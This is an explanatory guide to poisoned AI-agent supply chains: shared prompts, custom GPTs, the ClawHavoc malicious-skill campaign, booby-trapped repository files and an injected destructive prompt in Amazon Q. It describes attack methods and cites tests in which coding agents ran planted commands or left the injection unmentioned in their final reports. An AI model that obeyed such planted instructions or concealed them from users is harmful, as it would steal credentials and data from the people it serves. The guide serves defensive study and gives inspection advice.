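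The next step is to read the text and check what each sentence contributes to the task. A prompt for writing product descriptions does not need to mention earlier conversations, saved memories or an unfamiliar web address. PromptBase buyers cannot do this check until they have paid. If anything looks wrong, it is better to ask for a refund, or lose a few dollars, than to run the prompt to find out what it does.

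Users can then test the prompt with dummy data, in an account with no history, saved memories or connected services. For a cover letter prompt, they could invent an applicant, address and phone number. Several inputs that resemble the intended use make a better test than one, because PromptBase's reviewers may have seen only the seller's example. An empty reply, an unexpected image or a link that the task doesn't call for is a reason to stop.

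A developer should run the test with a new API key that has a low spending limit, and cancel the key afterwards. They should also record the program's outgoing connections, which should go only to the model provider they chose. The "Try It" button on a library's website does not replace this test. With AgentSmith, clicking it and entering a question was enough to expose a key, and the user could not see where the request went.

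Users should keep a local copy of the exact text they tested and run only that copy. PromptBase buyers can receive updates from the seller, and a program that fetches a prompt by name may later get a different text. Users should save any new version separately, compare it with the old one and test it before switching. In a company, only a few people should be able to change the saved prompts, and a second person should review each change, as with program code.

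Anyone who has run a shared prompt with an unknown server in its settings should replace every key it could have exposed, because deleting the prompt doesn't cancel a stolen key. They should also check the usage logs for activity they don't recognise.

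## Skills and agents installed from agent stores

An installed skill stays on the machine, and the agent uses it whenever a task seems to match, whereas a user who buys a prompt decides each time whether to paste it in. Skills can also contain programs, unlike most marketplace prompts. Criminals have used agent stores much more than prompt marketplaces, and in early 2026 researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in a single store.

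### What happens when a user installs a skill

A skill's folder contains at least a text file called SKILL.md, with a name, a short description and the instructions themselves. It may also hold reference documents and scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains how its agent, Claude, loads a skill in stages:

1. When the agent starts, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context.
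2. If the model judges that a skill suits the current task, it reads the whole of SKILL.md.
3. The model opens the other files only if it needs them, and it can run a script without reading the code.

A skill's description is in the context of every conversation, even if the user never needs the skill. An instruction further down in SKILL.md does nothing until a matching task comes up, which may be weeks later. A malicious script can run without its contents ever entering the model's context.

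Anthropic made the skill format an open standard in December 2025. According to a course by Panaversity, the same folder now works in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other agents, so a malicious skill can work across them too.

OpenClaw, the agent involved in most known cases, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and its public store is ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the install command copies a skill's folder into one agent's workspace, or into a shared folder if the user wants every agent on the machine to have it. The agent picks up the new skill at its next turn, even in a conversation already under way.

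The workspace folder also has the highest priority when two skills share a name, so a downloaded skill can replace one that came with OpenClaw. The software logs a warning when this happens, but a user who never checks the logs will miss it.

A skill uses the agent's account and access rights rather than its own, and the agent often has the user's files, email and passwords. Unit 42 points out that nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any service where the agent is already logged in. A skill for converting recipes has the same access as one for managing a mailbox if both run in the same agent. OpenClaw lets users choose which skills are visible to each agent, but warns that this list does not limit what the agent can do on the command line.

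VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes five ways attackers have abused OpenClaw skills: to run commands remotely, spread to other systems, keep access to the machine, steal data, and change how the agent behaves in later sessions. Deleting the skill may not undo the change in the agent's behavior.

### Three kinds of store

Some stores keep copies of the skills that people upload. Others list skills that remain in their authors' GitHub repositories. In a third group, the agents run on the company's servers and users install nothing.

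| | Hosts uploads | Indexes GitHub | Runs the agents itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ClawHub | skills.sh | OpenAI's GPT Store |
| Who can publish | In February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old | Anyone with a public repository | Anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT |
| What the user receives | A copy of the folder | A copy of the folder, usually from the author's repository | A chat with the agent |
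| What the user can read first | All the files | All the files | The name, description and sample questions |
| What a malicious item can reach | Whatever the user's agent can reach | Whatever the user's agent can reach | What the user types or uploads, and any service connected to the agent |

The differences matter most after someone finds a malicious item. ClawHub can delete its copy, which stops new installations. A catalogue can remove the listing, but the repository stays online, and anyone with the address can install from it, until its owner or GitHub takes it down. A company that runs the agents itself can switch one off for everyone at once.

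That control also means users cannot inspect much. Anyone can open a SKILL.md file in a text editor, but only the person who built a custom GPT (OpenAI's name for these agents) can see its standing instructions.

### Custom GPTs

In *GPTRACKER*, the largest study of such a store, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the GPT Store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected details of 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each one's name, description and sample questions against OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs with the highest scores and agreed that 2,051 of them, about 0.3% of all those collected, broke the rules.

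Most of these GPTs endangered other people or OpenAI's reputation, and only sometimes the user. The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Many in the fraud group offered to disguise AI-written text from detectors, and gambling tips were common in the economic harm group. People who choose such a GPT generally know what they are getting, as do those who download a jailbreak prompt.

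Shen and colleagues found a more relevant danger in the links that GPT builders display. OpenAI lets builders show a domain they own as a clickable link beside their name. The researchers ran these domains through VirusTotal and counted a domain as malicious if at least four security companies had flagged it. They found 50 such domains on 446 GPTs. One builder had made 80 GPTs, including a coding assistant and a logo designer, that all linked to the same suspected malware site. Users had 139,435 interactions with GPTs linked to that site, but nobody knows how many people clicked the link.

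OpenAI acted fairly quickly once researchers gave it a list of rule-breaking GPTs. They reported 1,804 on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later. Many had been in the store for months, even though OpenAI already used automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. Five builders made new versions after a removal, one of whom only dropped the word "JAILBROKEN" from the title.

The researchers acknowledge that a GPT with an innocent description, no suspicious domain and a harmful instruction in its hidden prompt would have passed both of the study's tests. Their figure of 2,051 therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of poisoned GPTs, and the data are now two years old.

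A GPT can also pass on what users tell it. OpenAI says builders cannot see people's conversations, but a builder can connect a GPT to an outside service, which receives whatever the GPT sends. In the 2024 data, about 2.6% of ordinary GPTs had such a connection, compared with 4.4% of rule-breaking ones. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, examined 5,286 GPTs and counted 44,102 separate items of information that these GPTs could include in requests to outside services. Much of this may be legitimate; for example, a travel GPT has to send a destination to an outside service to look up flights.

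### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub had far weaker controls than the GPT Store when OpenClaw became popular in January 2026. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. At least 14 appeared over the next two days, mostly disguised as cryptocurrency tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

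Koi Security (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company, had used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked its findings himself. They identified 341 malicious skills, of which 335 used nearly identical methods and seemed to belong to one campaign.

The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something to steal, or simply a lot of people. Koi Security counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency wallets and trading, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, and 34 for the betting site Polymarket. Another 17 offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google services. There were 28 fake updaters, and 29 skills had names that resembled ClawHub's own installation tool. (The company's categories add up to 345, ten more than the campaign total, so some of these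 figures must be slightly off.)

The SKILL.md files looked professional. Antiy CERT describes documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, that explained the tool's features in detail. Each had a section called "Prerequisites" or "Setup", which claimed the skill needed a helper program. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside it. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal.

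The supposed helper program was malware. The Windows download was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The Mac command installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT found that it also displays a fake dialog box to obtain the computer's password.

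This is the same technique as ClickFix, with a skill's documentation in place of a fake error page. The request would not have seemed odd, because genuine skills often need other programs, and OpenClaw's format has a field for listing them. Tests by another company, described below, confirmed that an agent with access to the command line can also carry out the step without the user.

Six of the 341 skills worked differently. Three told users to install a fake login tool. Two were working Polymarket search tools, each with an extra line among hundreds that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran an ordinary search. The last was a weather assistant that sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which contained the user's keys to paid AI services, to an outside address. Users could have lost data to the last three skills even if they refused every suspicious "prerequisite".

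ClawHub's operators removed most of the skills within days, but the attackers kept uploading more. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a fake "clawhub" skill with 7,743 downloads. The store removed it on 3 February, and the attacker published a near-identical copy under a slightly different name the same day. By 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi Security had found 824 malicious ones. Some of the newer ones were disguised as security scanners.

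It is hard to say how many people lost anything. On 5 February, Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still online, with 14,285 downloads between them. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, reported almost 7,000 downloads for another account. People who downloaded a skill may not have followed its fake setup instructions, and ClawHub's download figures were easy to falsify.

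### Why the counts differ

Reports on ClawHavoc give totals ranging from 341 to almost 1,200. The highest figure is one of the earliest, so the range is not evidence that the campaign kept growing.

| Source | Date | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February 2026 | 341 | The 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | 1,184 | Every package in ClawHub's history, including deleted ones |
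| Koi Security | 16 February 2026 | 824 | The audit extended as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills |
| Acronis | Spring 2026, repeated in November | 575 or more | Skills from 13 accounts |

Antiy CERT counted skills that were no longer in the store, which explains much of the gap. Each time attackers reupload a removed skill, a historical total grows, while the number available stays about the same. Antiy CERT also used the name ClawHavoc for the whole episode, so its total includes skills that Koi Security kept separate, such as the weather assistant.

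The Acronis figure of over 575 malicious skills is the most likely to mislead, because it can be mistaken for a new wave. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Acronis, a security and backup company, had found skills posing as utilities that installed trojans, infostealers and cryptocurrency miners. SecurityWeek had already reported close to 600 skills from 13 accounts in the spring. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* attributes 334 of the skills to one account and 199 to another, and the same two accounts top Antiy CERT's list, with 677 and 390.

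Two accounts produced about 90% of both the Antiy CERT and the Acronis totals, so most of the skills that Acronis found probably belong to the campaign that other companies had described in February. Adding the totals would count many skills more than once. ClawHavoc is good evidence that a few people can flood an open store within days, but weaker evidence of how many criminals are interested in doing so. Audits with other criteria can also give much lower figures. *ClawdPwned*, for example, found 49 likely malicious skills out of 2,556.

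### How a malicious skill gets chosen

The ClawHavoc attackers tried to get people to install their skills by borrowing names that people already trusted, such as Google Workspace and Yahoo Finance. They also relied on typing errors, with names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". OpenClaw had changed its name twice, which made impersonation easier because many users were unsure what the real project was called. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told The Stack that impostors took over the project's old account names within hours of one change.

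Attackers also benefited from uploading many copies of the same tool. Koi Security's list contains more than two dozen copies of a YouTube summariser whose names differ only in a few random characters at the end. Someone searching for a YouTube summariser had a good chance of seeing at least one copy, and removing one left the others in place.

Most people choosing between similar skills will probably take the popular one. In January 2026, O'Reilly showed that popularity could be faked on ClawHub, then known as ClawdHub. He published a skill there called "What Would Elon Do?" with a harmless backdoor in it. 404 Media reports that he used a script to add 4,000 downloads. He told The Stack that the store did not limit how fast downloads could arrive or check whether they all came from the same person. The skill rose to the top of the charts, and developers in seven countries installed it before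 he ended the experiment.

This tested both the store and its users. The fake downloads made the skill visible, and real people then gave a stranger's code access to their machines. O'Reilly partly blames the agent's design. He says OpenClaw asked for permission so often that by the tenth request users were clicking "Allow" just to dismiss it.

Skills are still worth reading, because some attacks are visible in the text. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites were in plain view in SKILL.md, and a suspicious reader could have stopped before following them. He also argues that reading a skill no longer protects anyone, because an innocent-looking text may lead the model to do something harmful, but that is true only of some skills.

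Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a separate flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without limit. The security company demonstrated the flaw with a plausible skill for managing Outlook email and meetings, the sort of tool that would need access to a company mailbox.

### Orca's tests on another marketplace

Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the same problem as ClawHub's in a prominent marketplace that it does not name. The installer there usually fetches skills from GitHub. The site accepted reports of new installations without checking that they were real, so Orca's researchers could inflate the install count of any skill. They pushed one of their own skills to several thousand installs and onto the marketplace's homepage, and real users then installed it.

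The researchers also found that a new skill silently replaced any installed skill of the same name, even one from a different author. To exploit this, they published a skill that looked harmless but contained instructions for the agent to install a second one. The second skill had the same name as a widely used skill maintained by the marketplace's operator, so it overwrote the original. A user who then checked the list of installed skills would have seen only the familiar name.

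Two of the attacks also depended on changing a skill after its first security scan or after users had installed it. In all three, the skills contacted the researchers and reported the computer's name and network address. Orca Security recorded connections from different networks and types of machine, so real users' agents had carried out the instructions. The payload was harmless, but the same instructions could have fetched an infostealer.

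### Deciding whether to install a skill

Before installing a skill, users can consider whether they need it. Agents can already do many of the jobs that ClawHavoc's skills advertised, such as summarising a page or looking up a share price. If the task needs special instructions, the user can write them, because a basic SKILL.md is only a few lines of text. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to record a method that worked well as a new skill. Creating a skill this way takes a little longer than downloading one, but it doesn't bring in a stranger's code.

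Users who still want a ready-made skill should next check who publishes it. A skill for a company's product should come from that company, preferably through a link on its own website. Searching the store by name is riskier because the store has many imitations. On ClawHub, users should install with the full reference, which includes both the owner's name and the skill's name. Orca Security advises treating a skill that has a well-known name but comes from a different repository as hostile until proven otherwise.

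The user should then compare the access the skill requires with the job it does. A weather skill needs a location and access to a weather service, but it does not need to read the agent's configuration file. Skills that claim to do everything are especially suspect because they give an attacker an excuse to request access to everything. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a fake skill that offered to connect an agent to many services at once and requested sensitive developer keys and access to personal accounts. The skill had more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks.

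Users have to open all of a skill's files to find out what access it needs. Anthropic recommends paying special attention to scripts, software dependencies, and instructions to connect to outside addresses. Any second skill listed for installation needs its own review. If the skill requires another program, the user should get it from the program's maker rather than the link in SKILL.md. If the program is available only from the skill author's link, the user has good reason not to install the skill.

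A custom GPT has no files for users to open. Users can check whether it contacts an outside service and, if it does, should assume that the service may receive anything they type. They should avoid links on the GPT's page that lead to trading platforms or downloads.

Several things that look reassuring in a store provide almost no evidence of safety:

| Signal | Why it proves little |
|---|---|
| Downloads or installs | O'Reilly, Silverfort and Orca Security all showed that outsiders could inflate the figures |
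| A high place in the rankings | It may depend on the same figures |
| Long, polished documentation | ClawHavoc's files ran to hundreds of lines |
| Links to the publisher's social media | In the GPT Store, 7.8% of rule-breaking builders had linked a LinkedIn account, against 5.5% of others |
| A listing in the official store | In early 2026, almost anyone could get one |

Stores now also display scan results. ClawHub shows them on each skill's page, and skills.sh shows verdicts from three scanners. A warning is a reason not to install a skill, but a clean result covers only what the scanner examined on the day it ran.

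A user who decides to go ahead should install the skill for a single agent, ideally one without access to email, wallets or work accounts. Companies that use OpenClaw can enforce such decisions centrally with the `security.installPolicy` setting. It runs a check of the company's choosing before any skill is installed or updated, and blocks the change unless the check returns a valid approval. A company could use this to limit staff to a list of skills that a colleague has read.

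## Public repositories opened with a coding agent

Developers regularly download other people's projects to use a library, fix a bug or take a test for a job. Besides source code, which does nothing until it is run, a repository often contains editor tasks, instructions for a coding agent and settings for the agent's tools. Some of these take effect as soon as a developer opens the folder or starts an agent in it. Unlike a skill from a store, which a user chooses to install, these files arrive with the code.

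### Files that take effect automatically

The Google Cloud article *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) divides the files that matter into four groups: what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends.

| Group | Example | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| What executes | `.vscode/tasks.json`, a list of commands for the editor VS Code | When a developer opens the folder, if the file asks for this and the editor allows it |
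| What instructs | `AGENTS.md`, guidance for coding agents | When an agent starts a session in the folder |
| What connects | `.amazonq/mcp.json`, a list of MCP servers for Amazon's coding assistant | When the developer activates the assistant, which now asks for permission |
| What extends | A `.vsix` file, which contains an extension for VS Code | After installation, when the editor loads the extension |

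AGENTS.md is an instruction file, which a coding agent loads automatically. It typically explains how to build the software and what code style the team prefers. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent adds the text to its context at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. One malicious AGENTS.md can reach several agents, because OpenAI's agent Codex and the editor Cursor both read the file. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September it has also read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md.

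A model may refuse a malicious instruction in AGENTS.md, but the editor runs the commands in tasks.json without involving a model. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra note that antivirus engines often miss both kinds of file because each is valid text and contains no malicious program.

### Fake coding tests

In March 2026, somebody submitted a tasks.json file from a folder named "coding-challenge" to VirusTotal. Editors such as VS Code read this file when the user opens the project. According to Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, the file led to code on Gist, GitHub's snippet-sharing service, and that code then ran in the computer's memory. For several days, no antivirus engine flagged the file. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident response company, confirmed the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker the company tracks but did not name.

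The snippets were disguised as legitimate tools, including Nvidia's CUDA software. They closely resembled snippets used in campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea, in which attackers approach IT professionals with what looks like a technical challenge. Google's article doesn't report how many people opened this repository.

A job test suits this attack well because the candidate expects a stranger's project, has a reason to open it quickly, and may not want to annoy a possible employer with questions. Someone who would never paste an unknown command into a terminal can still fall for it, because the editor supplies the command.

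### Settings that redirect an agent's traffic

A coding agent sends prompts and source code to the company that runs its model, but a settings file can change where they go. Google found two unrelated `settings.json` files that made Claude Code send its traffic to third parties instead of Anthropic. Both included an API key for the new service. As in the AgentSmith attack on LangSmith's prompt library, the third party could read whatever the user sent and tamper with the replies. With a coding agent, it could also insert flaws into the user's code.

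One of the files also turned off usage reports, error reports and cost warnings. The company behind its server had no verifiable legal entity, offered contact only through Discord and Telegram, and accepted only cryptocurrency. Both a thief and a reseller of cheap access to Claude might operate this way, and the reseller's customers would install the settings on purpose. The samples are therefore weaker evidence of an attack than the coding test. Even if the files came from resellers, a developer who picked up either one with a repository would lose control of their data.

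Claude Code used to apply some project settings too early. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes flaws that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. CVE-2026-21852 let a repository redirect traffic, including the user's login tokens, before Claude Code notified the user. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. CVE-2025-59536, fixed in version 1.0.111, let a repository run commands before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder.

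### The Amazon Q flaw

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a similar flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, allowed an attack in four steps:

1. A developer downloads a malicious repository and opens it in VS Code with Amazon Q installed.
2. When the developer activates Amazon Q, it reads `.amazonq/mcp.json` and starts every MCP server on the list. The entry for a server is just a command, so an attacker can put any command there.
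3. The new program inherits the developer's environment, which often includes keys for cloud services and other passwords.
4. The program uses those keys or sends them to the attacker.

In Wiz's test, the command used the developer's Amazon cloud login to look up whose account it was, then sent out the answer. A real attacker could have stolen the login keys, and with them any access the developer had to live systems.

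Wiz and AWS disagree about how much the developer had to do for the attack to work. Wiz writes that Amazon Q loaded the file with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), says that the attack worked only if the user agreed to trust the workspace when prompted. The Hacker News (2026) also includes that step. Wiz and AWS may be referring to different prompts. The editor asks whether the user trusts a folder in general, but Amazon Q did not ask for approval of the specific programs it was about to start.

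Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon released a fix on 12 May in version 1.65.0 of the underlying software. Amazon Q now asks the user before it starts an MCP server from a project's settings. Users should have at least version 1.69.0, which also fixes a bug that could let a project reach files outside its own folder. The software normally updates itself, although a company's network may block this. Neither Wiz nor AWS reports an attack that used the flaw.

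Wiz lists related flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and another AI editor, Windsurf, as well as one in VS Code from 2020. GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, lists one in Kiro, Amazon's AI editor, where planted text could make the agent add a command to tasks.json. The editor could then run that command when someone opened the folder. Amazon fixed this in version 0.11.

### An AGENTS.md file that installed malware

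The best-documented attack through an instruction file used an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder rather than a repository. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a malicious package from the JavaScript registry npm, as the file instructed. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* describes the file as 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines, with the instruction to install the package presented as a set-up step near the end. None of the package's code ran, and npm has since removed it.

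Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects a website, because a webpage can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems restrict downloaded programs for this reason, but they treat AGENTS.md as harmless text. The researchers built such a page, and Codex then ran the malware on an isolated test machine. This proves the method works, but not that the customer's file came from a website.

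In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code ran it in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Forever Security also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. KIberblick points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

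In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, security engineer Marc David (2026) advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they do not control. This applies to repositories too, since many people unpack projects in Downloads. If they then start the agent in Downloads instead of the project folder, it will load any AGENTS.md file there.

### Extensions

An editor extension is a program that usually has broad access to the developer's files and passwords. A repository can recommend extensions in `.vscode/extensions.json`, but the developer has to agree to install them.

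A familiar name doesn't guarantee that an extension is safe. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. It affected people on Windows and macOS who installed or updated to version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from there. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were safe.

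Google's samples include a VS Code extension for a testing tool containing protest software that wrote an empty file named with a political message. It did little damage, but no antivirus engine had flagged it more than a week after its submission. Another extension, a public AI coding assistant, silently sent the user's clipboard contents to a remote server. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra think it was probably not malicious, though developers often copy passwords and keys through the clipboard.

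### Shared rules files

Instruction files for some editors are called rules files. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) give `.cursorrules` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md` as examples in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. A developer can receive a rules file with a repository or copy one that somebody has shared, much like a prompt from a library. The security company Pillar Security gave an early warning about malicious rules files in March 2025, calling the attack "Rules File Backdoor".

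Later that year, in *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the risk with 314 malicious instructions. They loaded a poisoned rules file, gave the editor an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it ran. With Cursor in automatic mode, 67 to 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates of 41 to 84% in tests on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These figures are for 2025 versions of both products, so they don't show how well the attacks work on current ones.

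Attackers can also use a poisoned file to try to make an agent write insecure code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested instruction files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering practice. The researchers gave 36 programming tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two Chinese models. Compared with runs without the file, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points. Four of the six changes were improvements, and all six were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect.

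The agents differed more in what they reported to the developer. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. One message explained that it had left out extra checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md, and warned that bad input could still cause an error. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final message, even when its reasoning had identified the file as an attack. Recognising the attack didn't reliably improve security. In 18 sessions where the reasoning identified one, three results were less secure than without the file and two were more secure.

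Software companies have fixed flaws that let a project start programs without consent, but an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have nothing to patch. This leaves the developer responsible for reading the file.

### Tests on poisoned repositories

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of coding agents on poisoned repositories. The researchers took 20 real projects in four programming languages and added a command that sent a file from the computer to a test server. The command was in a build or test file or, in half of the runs, in a separate script that the file called. The researchers then asked agents to do one of four common jobs and let them act without approval. The table gives the share of runs in which the data got out when the agents had no extra skills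 or rules.

| Job | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45% | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Install and build the project | 30% | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Add a feature | 12% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Fix a bug | 4% | 11% | 1% | 5% |

Each figure comes from about 150 runs. GPT-5.4 leaked data far more often in Codex than in OpenCode, so the software around a model, as well as the model itself, affects how often data leaks. Newer models have come out since, and the exact rates will have changed.

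The job the agent was given made a large difference to how it treated the poisoned file. In one pair of runs on a popular JavaScript library, the agent told to install the project checked the build file, spotted the suspicious step and warned the user. The agent told to run the tests treated the poisoned test file as part of the job and ran it. In the main experiment of 1,920 runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 warned the user in 35% of installation runs but only 9% of test runs.

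A developer who ran those tests by hand would have leaked the same data. The experiment therefore measures whether agents inspect code before running it more than whether they obey planted instructions. An agent with approvals switched on might also do better, because the user could refuse.

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) put an instruction to run a harmless script at the top of the README, the file that introduces a project, in 100 repositories. The user asked only what the project did and how it was organised. The agent, OpenCode with the open model gpt-oss-120b, ran the script in 27% of sessions on the most modular projects and 44% on the least modular. Agents don't necessarily load a README automatically, but this one opened it in roughly nine out of ten sessions. The results cover one fairly small model,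 and a stronger one may run the script less often. They show that asking an agent to explain a project is not always a safe way to inspect it.

The two experiments had different results on whether written security rules help. In a smaller test by Day and colleagues, an AGENTS.md file that banned running scripts from the repository cut the attack success rate from 26% to 10%. Zhu and colleagues found that security rules led to more warnings but no clear fall in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the command had run. The results probably differ because an agent can summarise a project without running its code, but can't run the tests without doing so. Either way, rules leave too much risk for a computer with valuable passwords on it.

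Attacks on visitors' agents through a README seem to be very rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub for text that agents receive but human visitors can't see, and found four attacks. Such an attack normally requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, although outsiders can also get poisoned text into a trusted project. The count covers only hidden text in READMEs, so it excludes visible instructions, AGENTS.md files and poisoned settings, and would not have included the fake coding test.

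### A first look at an unfamiliar repository

A developer can inspect a project before any of its files take effect. If the coding agent is started before the inspection, it may already have loaded the file the developer wanted to check.

1. Open the folder in restricted mode. VS Code and similar editors ask whether the user trusts a new folder, and the answer should be no until the inspection is over. Restricted mode stops tasks from running automatically and limits many extensions. If the new folder is inside one that the user already trusts, the editor may not ask, so unfamiliar projects need a separate place. Extensions can also behave differently from the editor, as Wiz says Amazon Q did. Turning off AI extensions or using a plain text editor avoids this problem.

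2. List the files that agents and editors use. The main instruction files are `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `.cursorrules`, `.windsurfrules` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, plus any `SKILL.md`. Settings and tasks are usually in folders such as `.vscode`, `.cursor`, `.claude` and `.amazonq`, or in a file called `.mcp.json`. Many file managers hide names that begin with a dot, so the user may have to turn on hidden files. Subfolders can contain further copies.

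3. Read these files as raw text. GitHub's normal view leaves out comments that an agent would receive, so the developer should use the raw view or a text editor that marks invisible characters. Commands, downloads, unfamiliar web addresses and requests for passwords all need an explanation. An instruction to keep something from the user is a reason to stop. One of Google's samples, a skill file that stole keys under the pretext of "maintenance", told the agent not to mention this because it might cause confusion. If a file calls a script, the developer has to read the script as well.

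4. Remove what the project doesn't need. For a first look, a stranger's agent settings and MCP servers are rarely necessary, and the developer can delete them from the local copy. The same goes for an instruction file if its contents are unclear. Build and test files have to stay, and Zhu and colleagues showed that these can be poisoned too.

5. Start the agent only in an environment without secrets, such as a sandbox with no cloud logins, saved passwords or personal files. This should happen before the first question, even if the question is only what the project does. Approvals should stay on, especially for installing the project and running its tests. A job candidate can do the whole test there, or ask the employer for one that works in a browser.

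A company can make some of these decisions for its staff. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend a policy on which agent-facing files a repository may contain, with an automated review before anyone adds or changes one. They also advise companies to restrict each agent to the files and services it needs.

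## Pull requests and issues sent to open-source projects

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue or submit a pull request on an open-source project there. An issue is a public post for reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the project's files, which a maintainer either merges (accepts into the project) or rejects.

An attacker can get harmful text into a project through a pull request, and the text then reaches everyone who installs the next version. The attacker can also write the issue or pull request itself as a prompt injection. Many projects now have an AI agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests, and the agent may have access to the project's passwords while it reads them. The injection can work even if every maintainer would have rejected the pull request.

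### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code that contained an attacker's prompt. The prompt instructed the coding assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together most of the events from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub.

| July 2025 | What happened |
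|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 UTC | The attacker's account posts an abusive complaint about Amazon Q as an issue. |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The same account adds the destructive prompt to a backup file, outside the main version of the code. |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The account changes the packaging script in the main version so that it fetches the backup file. The script does this only for a production release, so tests show nothing. |
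| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the prompt inside. |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers remove the change to the script. Three people review the removal, which is unusual for this project. |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases the clean version, 1.85.0. |
| 23 July | The news site 404 Media breaks the story, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes a security bulletin. |
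| 25 July | AWS updates the bulletin and explains in a second one how the attacker got in. |

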